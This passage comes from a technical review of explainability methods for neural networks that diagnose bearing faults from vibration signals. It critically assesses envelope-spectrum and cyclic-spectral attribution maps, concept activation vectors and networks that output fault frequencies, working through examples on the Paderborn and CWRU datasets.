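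The better method changes the network's input before computing the map. Let T be an invertible transform that turns the signal x into components z, such as the lines of a spectrum. The analyst places the inverse transform in front of the trained network:

f̃(z) = f(T⁻¹(z))

The extended network f̃ gives the same output as f for every recording and needs no training. Any attribution method applied to f̃ scores the components z instead of the samples x. *Explanation Space* (2024) describes this construction for time series in general, and *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) does the equivalent for layer-wise relevance propagation.

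If the inverse transform is linear, each component k adds a waveform bₖ to the signal, scaled by zₖ. The chain rule then gives

∂f̃/∂zₖ = Σₙ bₖ[n] · gₙ

where gₙ is the ordinary gradient for sample n. The frequency map thus comes from the same gradients as the time map and draws no extra information from the network. It adds up effects that the time map scatters over thousands of samples, and an engineer can compare the totals with a calculated frequency.

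### From the waveform to the envelope spectrum

For bearings, the most useful components are the lines of the envelope spectrum, where an engineer would look for BPFO. But many different signals have the same envelope, so the envelope spectrum alone can't be turned back into a waveform. Decker and colleagues solved this by keeping the part of the signal that the envelope spectrum discards and holding it fixed.

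The derivation starts from the Hilbert transform x̂(t), the companion signal used in envelope analysis. Together with x(t) it forms a complex number, the analytic signal, which has a length and an angle at every moment:

x(t) + i·x̂(t) = e(t) · exp(iθ(t))

The length e(t) is the envelope and the angle θ(t) is the phase. Taking the real part of both sides gives x(t) = e(t)·cos θ(t). If Z is the Fourier transform of e, the network can be written as a function of the envelope spectrum:

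f̃(Z) = f(F⁻¹(Z) · cos θ)

F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform. Because θ stays fixed, the added step is linear. It builds an envelope from its spectral lines and multiplies each sample by a known number.

The earlier example of a 3,000 Hz tone that swells and fades 107 times a second shows what a score in this domain means. Its envelope is 1 + m cos(2π·107t), so the line at 107 Hz has height m, and

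∂f̃/∂m = Σₙ gₙ · cos(2π·107tₙ) · cos(2π·3000tₙ)

Raising m strengthens both the 2,893 Hz and 3,107 Hz lines in the ordinary spectrum. A frequency map of the raw signal would therefore show two scores near the resonance, and an engineer would have to notice that they lie 107 Hz on either side of it, whereas the envelope map gives a single score at 107 Hz.

### Two scores for agreement with an engineer

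With the map on this axis, Decker and colleagues could replace judgement by eye with numbers. They defined a set I of informative lines, which are those within 2 per cent of BPFO or one of its multiples, and two scores for a map with values φᵢ. The informative attribution share is

IAS = Σ_{i∈I} |φᵢ| / Σᵢ |φᵢ|

and the informative signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, is

ISNR = 10 log₁₀ (Σ_{i∈I} φᵢ² / Σ_{i∉I} φᵢ²)

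If two informative lines have values of 3 and 1, and eight others have 0.5 each, the share is 4/8, or 50 per cent. The ratio uses squared values, so it is 10/2, or 7 dB. Squaring gives more weight to the single high peak, so many small, noisy values across a long spectrum affect the ratio less than the share.

Both scores ignore the sign, so a network that counted a peak at BPFO as evidence against an outer-ring fault would score as well as one that counted it as evidence for the fault.

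### Three networks on the Paderborn data

Decker and colleagues trained a convolutional network, a fully connected network and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a signal step by step. Each had to tell healthy bearings from those with outer-ring damage. The training set had 10,950 quarter-second signals at 1,500 rpm, and all the damage in it was artificial. One test used genuine damage at the same speed, and the other used genuine damage at 900 rpm. Recall is the share of faulty signals that a classifier detects, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct:

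| Classifier | Recall, training set | Recall, genuine damage | Recall, genuine damage at 900 rpm | Precision at 900 rpm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 95.6% | 58.1% | 99.4% |
| LSTM | 99.3% | 81.4% | 52.4% | 99.6% |
| Fully connected network | 99.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Envelope-spectrum rule | 81.5% | 75.1% | 84.4% | 65.7% |

About 45 per cent of the signals at 900 rpm were faulty, so the fully connected network's alarms were hardly better than random ones. The last row shows the results of the crude imitation of an engineer described earlier. Its F1 score at 900 rpm was 0.74 when its threshold was tuned to that data, against 0.73 for the convolutional network.

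They then computed envelope-spectrum maps with four attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and LIME, and for each network averaged the two scores over 200 signals it had classified as faulty. On training signals with damage that the envelope rule could detect, the convolutional network had the highest alignment, followed by the LSTM and the fully connected network, which is also their order on genuine damage. Alignment was much lower for faults that the rule missed, so Decker and colleagues infer that the networks recognise those faults by other characteristics.

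For one genuine fault, the convolutional network's map over time was unreadable, but its map over the envelope spectrum showed that the network had detected the fault mainly from the peak at BPFO. The fully connected network missed the same fault, and its map highlighted several unrelated peaks.

### How much the ranking proves

Performance on the training set would not have predicted this ranking, so the alignment scores added useful information. All three networks detected over 99 per cent of the training faults, and the fully connected network ranked second by recall.

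However, there are only three networks, which can be ordered in six ways, so a meaningless score would match the right order one time in six. The agreement between four attribution methods adds little evidence, since all four explained the same three networks. Someone who knew only the architectures might also have ranked the fully connected network last. It has separate weights for every position in the signal, so it has to learn to recognise a burst separately at each position, whereas a convolutional filter applies the same weights everywhere.

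The tests were also easier than they look, because only the damaged bearings were new to the networks. Three of the four Paderborn operating settings run at 1,500 rpm, so each bearing supplies 60 four-second recordings at that speed, or 960 quarter-second signals. The training set had about 5,250 healthy signals, more than five bearings can supply, so it must have included all six healthy bearings. The high precision of two networks at 900 rpm may be partly due to their training on those same six bearings.

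The contrast between detectable and undetectable faults has a simpler explanation than a change in how the networks classify signals. The rule selects signals with strong peaks at BPFO and its multiples, so a map that merely followed the envelope spectrum would score high on detectable faults and low on the rest.

At 900 rpm, the alignment scores were again higher for the convolutional network and the LSTM, but here each network's 200 signals were ones it had classified as faulty, rightly or wrongly. The fully connected network had a precision of 48.7 per cent, so about half of its signals would have come from healthy bearings. These have no outer-ring fault for a map to mark, so the network's low score was partly inevitable.

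### What would a meaningless map score?

Decker and colleagues don't give a chance level for their scores. The following calculation uses their settings but is not theirs.

The band around the k-th multiple of BPFO reaches 2 per cent either side, so its width is 0.04·k·BPFO. Ten such bands have a total width of

0.04 · (1 + 2 + … + 10) · BPFO = 2.2 · BPFO

and the last one ends at 10.2 times BPFO. They therefore cover 2.2/10.2, or 21.6 per cent, of the spectrum up to that point. Decker and colleagues count BPFO "and its 10 harmonics", which could also mean eleven bands, and these would cover 23.5 per cent. A completely even map over this part of the spectrum would thus place between a fifth and a quarter of its attribution on "informative" lines.

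The IAS, however, divides by the attribution over the whole spectrum. A quarter-second signal gives lines 4 Hz apart, so at 64,000 samples per second there are about 8,000 lines up to 32,000 Hz. At 1,500 rpm BPFO is 76.4 Hz, and the bands contain 41 lines if there are ten of them:

| Even map over | Lines in the fault bands | IAS | ISNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum up to the tenth band | 41 of 194 | 21% | −5.7 dB |
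| Whole spectrum | 41 of about 8,000 | 0.5% | −23 dB |

The realistic chance level lies between these rows, because an envelope changes slowly and so has most of its energy at low frequencies. If each burst faded with the 1.1 millisecond time constant of the simulation by Li and colleagues, the envelope line at ten times BPFO would be about a fifth as high as the line at BPFO. A share of 20 per cent could therefore be unremarkable or forty times the chance level, depending on how far up the spectrum a meaningless map would spread. The negative ISNR values reported for undetectable faults don't show which is the case, because an evenly spread map would also have a negative value.

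The bands cause a different problem at 900 rpm, where BPFO is 45.8 Hz. A band of 2 per cent either side runs from 44.9 to 46.7 Hz, but the nearest spectral lines are at 44 and 48 Hz, so the band around BPFO contains no line. Unless Decker and colleagues adjusted for this, even complete reliance on the peak at BPFO would not have counted as alignment. This may be one reason they found low alignment for every network at that speed. Longer signals would help, because a one-second signal gives lines 1 Hz apart.

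### What the fixed phase hides

The resonance frequency is part of the phase θ, which the method holds fixed. No line of the map can therefore represent a resonance, and if the network relies on one, that reliance has to appear as something else.

Take a network that measures only the average power of the signal. For the modulated tone with m = 0.8, that power is

½ · (1 + m²/2) = 0.50 + 0.16 = 0.66

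Starting from a silent baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns 0.50 to the constant part of the envelope and 0.16, nearly a quarter of the total, to the line at the fault frequency of 107 Hz. Yet the network would give the same output if the tone swelled 162 times a second, so it can't tell an outer-ring fault from an inner-ring one. The attribution would also be almost the same if the network measured power only in a band around 3,000 Hz, although the feature would then be a resonance of the machine. High alignment is therefore weaker evidence of an engineer's reasoning than Decker and colleagues suggest.

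Methods that remove parts of the envelope spectrum can also test the network on an unintended rhythm. If LIME removes the constant part of the same envelope, m cos(2π·107t) remains, which is negative half the time. An envelope can't be negative, so the altered waveform's actual envelope is the absolute value of this term, which rises and falls 214 times a second instead of 107.

Decker and colleagues later tested networks for physical concepts more directly, but an analyst can also keep the heat map and add a frequency axis to show the resonance.

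### Resonance and fault frequency on two axes

Chen and colleagues did this in *CS-SHAP*, which computes Shapley values in the cyclic-spectral domain. The transform starts from a spectrogram with energy S(f, t) and takes a second Fourier transform along each row:

C(f, α) = ∫ S(f, t) · e^(−i2παt) dt

The map plots |C(f, α)|² against f, the frequency at which the machine rings, and α, the rate at which that ringing swells and fades. Repeated impacts that excite a 3,400 Hz resonance 107 times a second appear as a spot where f is 3,400 Hz and α is 107 Hz, with further spots where α is a multiple of 107 Hz.

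The program needs the phases it saved at both stages to return to a waveform. It restores the phase of C, inverts the second transform to get the energies, and takes their square roots. It then restores the phase of the spectrogram and inverts the first transform. Altering the map can produce negative energies, which have no real square root, so the program has to correct them before taking the roots.

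Other versions of SHAP for vibration signals use the same construction with different transforms. *SHEP* compares four and credits the first two uses of frequency to Herwig and Borghesani (2023):

| Domain | Frequencies the map shows | What the method holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Resonances and steady tones | Phase of each spectral line |
| Envelope | Fault frequency | Phase of the signal, mean of the envelope, phase of its spectrum |
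| Time–frequency | Resonances, at each moment | Phase of the spectrogram |
| Cyclic-spectral | Resonances and fault frequency | Phase of the spectrogram, phase of its second transform |

The cyclic-spectral map avoids the error in the power example. The total energy of a row is C(f, 0), so the attribution for a network that measured only the average energy in each band would be at α = 0, with none at the fault frequency.

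It does not avoid a similar error for networks that respond to peaks. Suppose the energy in a band is 1 + cos(2παt), with a mean of 1 and a peak of 2, and the network outputs the peak. The Shapley rule assigns 1 to the mean and 1 to the oscillation at rate α. Half of the attribution then lies on the fault frequency, even though the network's output would be the same for any α. This case is realistic because the convolutional part of the network in the SHEP experiments ends with global max-pooling.

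### Signals with known components

Chen and colleagues tested their method on simulated signals, on CWRU recordings and on a gearbox, and judged its maps clearer and more accurate than earlier ones. *SHEP*, a later paper from the same group, also computes cyclic-spectral SHAP maps for simulated signals and lists their components:

| Component | Present in | Resonance | Impacts per second |
|---|---|---|---|
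| C₀ | All three classes | 1.5 kHz | 50 |
| C_H | Healthy | Random, 1 to 4 kHz | Random, 20 to 200 |
| C₁ | Fault 1 | 2.5 kHz | 100 |
| C₂ | Fault 2 | 3.5 kHz | 125 |

Each signal lasts 0.2 seconds, and its noise is as strong as the rest of the signal. A convolutional network classified 99.98 per cent of the test signals correctly. For a signal with fault 2, the maps attributed the classification to the presence of C₂ and the absence of C₁, and none of it to C₀.

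The result for C₀ is the most convincing part of the test. C₀ is about as strong as C₂ in the signal, so a method that only highlighted strong components would have marked both. SHAP can leave C₀ out because it replaces each part of the signal with values from other recordings, all of which also contain C₀.

Heat maps do not usually give credit to a missing component, but it is sensible for a classifier to use the absence of C₁, because that absence makes fault 1 less likely.

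The simulation does not show whether the network used the resonances or the impact rates, because C₂ always combines 3.5 kHz with 125 impacts a second and either is enough to identify fault 2. A network that responded to peaks in the 3.5 kHz band would give a bright spot at the right place on both axes. A few test signals with the pairs swapped, such as 3.5 kHz with 100 impacts a second, would have separated the two explanations.

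### Real bearings and gears

For the CWRU data, *SHEP* used one load, the smallest pit size and four classes, with 119 signals of 2,000 samples in each class. The cyclic-spectral map is computed from a spectrogram with 26 rows, which corresponds to windows of 50 samples. At 12,000 samples per second, each window lasts 4.2 milliseconds, less than half the gap between outer-ring impacts, so the map can show the impact rate, which the usual CWRU spectrograms do not. However, such short windows make the frequency resolution coarse, with rows 240 Hz apart.

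Before computing any attributions, the paper identifies the main components of each class from the recordings. The outer-ring fault has resonances at about 2.87 and 3.4 kHz whose amplitude rises and falls at BPFO. The inner-ring fault has resonances at 2.74 and 3.54 kHz whose amplitude rises and falls at BPFI, and a steady component at 1.46 kHz. Steady tones at multiples of the shaft rate dominate the healthy recordings.

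In the SHAP frequency maps, the presence of these tones counted as evidence for a healthy bearing, and their absence as evidence for inner-ring and ball faults. An engineer would not diagnose a pit from missing shaft vibration. Input scaling is a likely explanation. If the program divides each signal by its own standard deviation, as it did in the simulation, the strong bursts of a faulty bearing raise that deviation and so shrink every other component. The tones would then seem to fade even though the shaft vibrated as much as before. The frequency map is valuable here because it exposes a cue that has little to do with the fault and that a time map could hardly have shown.

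The components listed for CWRU came from inspecting the same recordings, so they are not ground truth as the simulation's components are. Agreement with them shows only that the map is plausible. Each class has only one damaged bearing, so the steady tone at 1.46 kHz might come from the inner-ring fault or from that particular assembly of the rig.

Telling faults apart can require two frequency axes. In the same study's helical gearbox, wear, pitting and a tooth crack all produced components modulated at 7.7 Hz, the rate at which the driven gear turns, but the carrier frequencies differed. The carrier was at twice the gear-mesh frequency for wear, at the gear-mesh frequency for pitting, and at 1.1 and 2.1 kHz for the crack. An envelope spectrum puts most of this evidence at 7.7 Hz, whereas a cyclic-spectral map separates it by carrier frequency.

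### A cheaper approximation

Shapley values take a long time to compute in these domains, because a cyclic-spectral map has more values than the signal it comes from. *SHEP* reduces the work in two ways. It groups neighbouring values into patches and scores each patch as a whole, and it replaces the average over all sets of parts with two extreme cases:

ψᵢ = ½ · [f(all) − f(all except i)] + ½ · [f(only i) − f(none)]

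"None" means every part comes from a background recording, and the program averages the outputs over several such recordings. The first bracket measures the effect of removing part i from the actual recording, and the second measures the effect of adding it to a background recording. The number of network runs now grows in proportion to the number of parts instead of doubling with each extra part.

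The formula is exact if parts affect the output only singly or in pairs. The Shapley value splits a pair's joint effect equally between the two parts, and *SHEP* does the same because the joint effect appears only in the first bracket and the sum of the brackets is halved. The formula fails when parts interact in larger groups. If any one of ten multiples of BPFO is enough to raise the score from 0 to 1, each has a Shapley value of 0.1. Removing one multiple while the other nine remain doesn't change the score, but adding one when none is present raises it by 1, so *SHEP* gives each multiple 0.5, for a total of 5 when the score rose by only 1.

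The paper wouldn't detect this error, because it compares maps by cosine similarity:

cos(p, q) = Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ / (√Σᵢpᵢ² · √Σᵢqᵢ²)

This measure ignores overall scale, so in the example it would be a perfect 1. On the CWRU data, most similarities between *SHEP* and SHAP were above 0.8, and they were higher with larger patches. Masking and scaling agreed with SHAP much less closely. At a similarity of 0.8, the best rescaled copy of one map leaves 36 per cent of the other's sum of squares unexplained. That is adequate for finding the main bands but not for ranking similar ones. The SHAP reference was itself an estimate from five random orderings of the parts.

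The savings in time are clear. These are the times for a single signal of the simulated data:

| Map | SHEP | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope, smallest patches | 2.4 s | 23.4 s |
| Cyclic-spectral, smallest patches | 130 s | 657 s |
| Cyclic-spectral, largest patches | 3.4 s | 50.6 s |

The paper suggests that real-time explanations are now feasible. This is optimistic for detailed cyclic-spectral maps, which take over two minutes to compute for a fifth of a second of vibration, though an engineer investigating an alarm could wait that long. Maps with the largest patches are fast to compute but too coarse for much of their purpose. On CWRU signals, each patch would be roughly 70 Hz wide along the α axis, while the outer-ring and inner-ring fault frequencies are only 55 Hz apart.

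### Choosing the domain

The choice of transform limits what an explanation can show. An envelope map can show only how fast the signal's amplitude rises and falls, and a frequency map can show only a frequency band. Kechris and colleagues therefore treat the choice of domain as part of the question. They also found that different transforms of the same signals gave different results in numerical tests.

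Recent work on other kinds of signal has not produced a generally best method. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026) trains a mask to hide as much of a spectrogram or wavelet transform as possible without changing the network's prediction. The mask located known features precisely in synthetic signals, but on two real data sets no method came first on every measure of quality.

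They also penalise the mask for marking places where the signal has almost no energy, which they regard as a source of noise in explanations. For bearing diagnosis, this would make maps look more sensible, but it would also discourage the mask from showing that the network relied on the absence of a component, as the network did with the shaft tones in the CWRU recordings. An engineer would want to know if a network responded to an empty part of the spectrogram.

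### A network that outputs a frequency

Even in the right domain, a heat map only gives scores, and someone still has to decide whether they agree with the calculated frequency. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis*, trained networks to output a fault frequency in hertz along with the class. A program can compare that frequency with the value calculated from geometry and shaft speed, and treat a large difference as a warning. Adding this output didn't measurably reduce accuracy, and the predicted frequency was off by about 6 Hz on average.

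The difference between the two frequencies identified wrong diagnoses well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.970 on the Paderborn data and 0.871 on recordings from Jiangnan University. The network's ordinary confidence did better on both, at 0.983 and 0.969, though the frequency check still helped among the most confident predictions. The check can't be applied when the network reports a healthy bearing, so it could not catch the 182 faults the network missed in the Paderborn test.

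A correct frequency also does not prove that the network measured it. For a given bearing, the fault class and shaft speed determine the fault frequency, so a network that recognises an outer-ring fault at 1,500 rpm by its resonances can output 76 Hz. The inputs had 1,024 samples, which is 16 milliseconds at the Paderborn data's full sampling rate. Since outer-ring impacts are 13.1 milliseconds apart, only about one input in five would contain two of them. In the rest, the network would have no interval to measure and would have to infer the frequency from something else.

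## Can a network be tested directly for reliance on the fault frequency?

An analyst can test for reliance on the fault frequency by simulating two sets of signals that differ only in their impact rate and measuring how a trained network responds to the difference. Decker and colleagues did this in 2023 with a method that Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) designed for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The user defines a concept by supplying examples of it, and the network needs no retraining. One of the method's first uses was to measure whether stripes raise a network's score for "zebra".

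### How concept activation vectors work

Decker and colleagues defined the concept "impacts at BPFO" with simulated vibration signals. Each signal consists of noise and a train of equal impacts, each of which produces a decaying tone. In the positive examples, the impacts always occur at BPFO for the given shaft speed, while the resonance frequency, decay time, strength, noise level and starting moment vary. In the negative examples, the impact rate also varies, so the two sets are meant to differ only in that rate. For inner-ring faults, BPFI replaces BPFO.

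The program runs all the examples through the trained network and records the activations a(x), the outputs of the neurons in one layer. It then fits a linear classifier, which separates the two sets with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector v is the unit vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the positive examples.

The next step uses real recordings. For a recording x of fault class c, the sensitivity

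S_c(x) = ∇ₐy_c(x) · v

is the rate at which the class score y_c changes as the activations move along v. With two neurons, a vector of (0.6, 0.8) and a gradient of (2, −1), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a little more of the concept raises the fault score. The final result, called the TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors"), is the share of recordings in a set X with positive sensitivity:

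TCAV_c = |{x ∈ X : S_c(x) > 0}| / |X|

A score of 1 means that the concept raises the fault score for every recording, 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect, and a score near 0 means that it consistently lowers the fault score. Because the formula uses only the sign of each effect, a tiny effect counts as much as a large one.

### Results for five networks

Decker and colleagues trained one-dimensional versions of five image networks to recognise healthy bearings, inner-ring faults and outer-ring faults. Four were convolutional networks (LeNet, AlexNet, ResNet and DenseNet), and the fifth was a vision transformer, which splits the signal into patches and compares them with one another. The CWRU inputs had 3,000 or 9,000 samples, enough to cover about 7 or 20 outer-ring impacts. The Paderborn inputs lasted a quarter of a second and were divided into separate data sets for artificial and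 genuine damage.

For each fault type and shaft speed, they took 100 real signals and simulated 200 positive and 200 negative examples. They repeated this with ten pairs of simulated sets and averaged the scores. All the vectors came from the last layer before the output.

The linear classifier could reliably separate the two sets only in DenseNet and ResNet. Both networks have shortcut connections that carry a layer's output past the next layers. Decker and colleagues suggest that these connections may make the concept easier to distinguish. Yet all five networks were highly accurate on the CWRU data, and on the Paderborn data DenseNet and ResNet tended to be less accurate than AlexNet and the transformer.

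Decker and colleagues computed TCAV scores only for the two networks that passed this check. On the CWRU data, DenseNet scored higher than ResNet for every fault and speed, although the two networks were almost equally accurate, so Decker and colleagues would prefer DenseNet on a real machine. On the Paderborn data with artificial damage, most scores for both networks were around one half or well below it. Decker and colleagues conclude that the networks used other patterns to classify these signals. That fits the scores near one half, but the much lower ones suggest that simulated impacts at the fault frequency counted as evidence against the correct fault.

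On genuine damage, DenseNet scored about 80 per cent for outer-ring faults at both shaft speeds and much lower for inner-ring faults. It was also more accurate on outer-ring faults, recognising 1,013 of 1,136 signals (89 per cent), compared with 772 of 1,289 (60 per cent) for inner-ring faults. Decker and colleagues read the low inner-ring score as a sign that the network makes little use of the fault frequency for those faults.

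This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one network and two fault types. Two pairs of numbers would fall in the same order half the time by chance. The simulation also fits outer-ring faults better than inner-ring faults, because all its impacts have equal strength, whereas the bursts from an inner-ring pit grow and shrink once per shaft turn. A network that had learnt the real inner-ring pattern might respond poorly to the simulated one.

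### What a failed separation proves

If the linear classifier fails, the layer may still contain the impact rate. Suppose one neuron's output equals the rate in hertz and no other neuron carries any information about it. For the CWRU bearing, every positive example gives 107, and the negative examples give values above and below it. A linear classifier can only set a threshold on this neuron. If the random rates are split evenly around 107, the best threshold gets all the positive examples right but only half the negative ones, for an accuracy of 75 per cent. A network that measured the impact rate perfectly would fail the check, even though a threshold on the same neuron would separate an outer-ring fault at 107 Hz from an inner-ring fault at 162 Hz.

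A curved boundary would solve this problem. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) describes a variant called concept activation regions, which doesn't require linear separation.

The test may also fail because of the simulated resonances. A network trained on one rig may respond to impacts only when they ring at that rig's resonances, so it might use the impact rate on real recordings but not respond to it in a simulated signal that rings at an unfamiliar frequency. A failed separation therefore shows only that the linear classifier found no direction in the tested layer that marks the fault frequency across these simulated signals. AlexNet and the transformer show that a network can reach high accuracy without such a direction.

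A successful separation also does not show that the network uses the concept. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *ICON decomposition* with a skin-cancer classifier. They trained the network on images without a microscope lens, so it could not have learnt to rely on one, and then pasted a picture of a lens into some of the test images. As the lens became more correlated with melanoma in the test images, a linear classifier attributed up to 12 per cent of the total importance to it. Scores from concept activation vectors also stayed high. Their own method, which accounts for correlations between concepts, attributed less than 1 per cent to the lens in the last two layers.

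For bearings, an untrained DenseNet would be a useful control because it might also separate the simulated sets fairly well. Decker and colleagues do not report this comparison.

### How much the scores prove

The choice of the last layer may have made the TCAV scores much less informative than they look. ResNet and DenseNet normally end with a linear layer, so the class score is

y_c = u_c · a + b_c

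where u_c holds the weights for class c and b_c is a constant. The gradient with respect to a is then u_c for every recording, and the sensitivity u_c · v is the same for all 100 signals. Each repetition would give a score of exactly 0 or 1. If Decker and colleagues took the gradient of this score directly at the inputs to the linear layer, an average of 0.8 means that the vector pointed the right way in eight of ten repetitions, not that 80 per cent of the recordings showed the effect. Ten random directions would give a split at least as uneven as eight to two about 11 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues typically used 500 repetitions and tested whether the average differed from 0.5.

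Testing an earlier layer would avoid this problem, but the result can depend on which layer is chosen. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network on pictures of simple shapes and tested the concept "cross" for one class. The score was high in one layer and low in another, although linear classifiers recognised shapes with over 93 per cent accuracy in every layer. They recommend testing several layers.

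They also show that a vector can represent two concepts at once. When all the red shapes in the training pictures were triangles, "red" scored high for the class of striped triangles, although the network classified every striped triangle correctly and probably didn't use colour. The same could happen in the bearing simulation. More impacts per second raise a signal's average power, so if most of the random rates are below BPFI, the vector for BPFI will partly represent higher power or more frequent impacts in general.

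The random choice of negative examples adds further uncertainty. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that the same concept can score 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. They proved that the variance of the vector is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random examples. The variance of the TCAV score does not necessarily fall as examples are added, because a recording's sensitivity, if near zero, can change sign after a very small change in the vector. Averaging the score over repeated runs does reduce its variance.

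In a simpler experiment that needs no vector or linear classifier, the analyst could keep the simulated resonance at one of the rig's own resonances, raise the impact rate gradually from BPFO to BPFI and record the class scores. If the network relied on the fault frequency, its prediction should switch from outer-ring to inner-ring fault somewhere in between. If the prediction changed only when the resonance moved, the network would be relying on the resonance.

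### Concepts found by clustering

Concept activation vectors can test only concepts the analyst thought of in advance. *CENDRe* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2026) instead extracts concepts from a convolutional network's activations and then locates them on a frequency axis.

Their program combines the activations of several layers into one vector z for each moment of the signal. It groups these vectors into 50 small clusters and merges the clusters into 2 to 10 concepts, choosing the number that gives the most clearly separated groups. To measure how strongly a concept is present at one moment, it compares z with the centre μ of its own cluster and the centres μⱼ of the J clusters that belong to other concepts:

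ρ = d(z, μ) − (1/J) Σⱼ d(z, μⱼ), with d(z, μ) = 1 / (1 + ‖z − μ‖)

An inverse Fourier transform placed in front of the network makes this presence score a function of the signal's spectrum. If P(f) is the power at frequency f and ρ̄ the average presence over the moments assigned to the concept, the map is

m(f) = ReLU(∂ρ̄ / ∂ log P(f))

The map therefore marks frequencies where more power would increase the concept's presence. A separate importance score measures how much these frequencies overlap with those that affect each class score.

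Holzapfel and colleagues first tried the method on synthetic signals whose two classes differed in a narrow frequency band. The maps over time had no readable pattern, while the maps over frequency had peaks in the correct bands. These examples are better evidence than the location score, which averaged 0.51 out of 1. A concept's score rises if it matches a band, but also if it matches everything outside the band. A completely even map therefore scores 0.5, and so would two perfect concepts that each marked only their own class's band.

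Each CWRU input lasted 171 milliseconds, long enough to contain 18 outer-ring impacts, so the network could have used the impact rate. The most prominent concept had a sharp peak near 2,000 Hz at the drive-end sensor, and others lay around 800 to 1,000 Hz. On the Paderborn data, two different architectures produced concepts in the same four frequency regions, at roughly 0.6 to 1.3, 2, 3.4 and 10 kHz.

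The bands lie far above the inner-ring and outer-ring fault frequencies, which are below 200 Hz in both data sets, although Holzapfel and colleagues write in their main text that the method identifies "characteristic fault frequencies". In their appendix, they more accurately place the Paderborn bands in the region of structural resonances. The agreement between architectures doesn't show whether the bands come from the fault or the test stand, since both networks learnt from the same stand. Lines 107 Hz apart within a band would reveal the impact rate, but Holzapfel and colleagues describe only where the bands lie.

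Holzapfel and colleagues' method works with any invertible, differentiable transform, so an analyst could replace the ordinary spectrum with the envelope spectrum, holding the signal's phase fixed as in the envelope-spectrum maps described earlier. A concept could then appear at BPFO itself. Removing the marked band from the recordings would also show whether the classification depends on it. They did not run this test on the bearing data.

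### Outputs an engineer can check

The network of Chen and colleagues outputs a fault frequency in hertz and marks the positions of impacts in the waveform. An engineer can compare these marks with the visible bursts. Whether either output explains the diagnosis depends on how the network produces it.

A shared encoder turns the signal into features, and separate output branches compute the class, the frequency and the impact positions from them. The class branch does not receive the predicted frequency, so changing that frequency would not change the diagnosis. Chen and colleagues' ablation is consistent with this. The network was 98.68 per cent accurate with all its outputs, 98.52 per cent when they trained it on the class alone, and 98.35 per cent when they fed random numbers to the frequency branch. These differences are about as large as the variation between training runs.

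The frequency could still be indirect evidence if the encoder had to measure the impact rate to predict it. Chen and colleagues tried to make that measurement necessary. The training target for a damaged bearing is its calculated fault frequency, which a network could infer from the fault class alone. They therefore stretched or compressed half of the training signals by a random factor r between 0.8 and 1.25 and multiplied the target by the same factor.

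This prevents a simple lookup but leaves another shortcut. Changing the speed of a whole recording shifts its resonances as well as its impact rate. At r = 1.1, an outer-ring frequency of 76 Hz becomes 84 Hz, and a resonance at 3,000 Hz moves to 3,300 Hz. The network can therefore infer r from the resonance frequency without measuring the interval between impacts. In a real machine, the resonances stay roughly where they are when the shaft speed changes, so the augmentation trains the network on a relation that doesn't hold there.

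Tests at several real speeds are more informative. On the Jiangnan University data, recorded at 600, 800 and 1,000 rpm, the average error was 6.10 Hz, compared with 9.37 Hz for the best single guess per fault class. The network therefore used some information about speed, but because there were only three speeds, it could have recognised each one from other features of the recordings.

One of Chen and colleagues' examples shows that the prediction needs little timing information. For an outer-ring fault in the Paderborn data, the network predicted 74.63 Hz, within 1.7 Hz of the calculated value. In the same signal, it marked a single impact region about 1.3 milliseconds long, far too short to contain two outer-ring impacts. Chen and colleagues presume that the prediction depends on features such as how quickly the resonance fades.

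The network's errors also suggest that the predicted frequency is not independent of the predicted class. When the network misclassified an inner-ring fault as a healthy bearing, the predicted frequency was usually near the shaft rate, which was the training target for healthy bearings. This would be expected if both outputs depend on the same misleading features.

The impact positions are even weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues made the training labels with a fixed procedure that smooths the signal's envelope and marks peaks at least 1.5 times its mean. The network therefore learns to find moments of high amplitude, which also occur in healthy bearings, and the positions it marks may not be the parts of the signal that determined the class.

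A network could instead be designed to output only a frequency, with a fixed rule choosing the class by comparing that frequency with the calculated BPFO and BPFI. The diagnosis would then depend on the frequency. Each input would have to contain several impacts, and the training data would have to include the same resonances at many shaft speeds, or the network could still infer the frequency from the rig's resonances.
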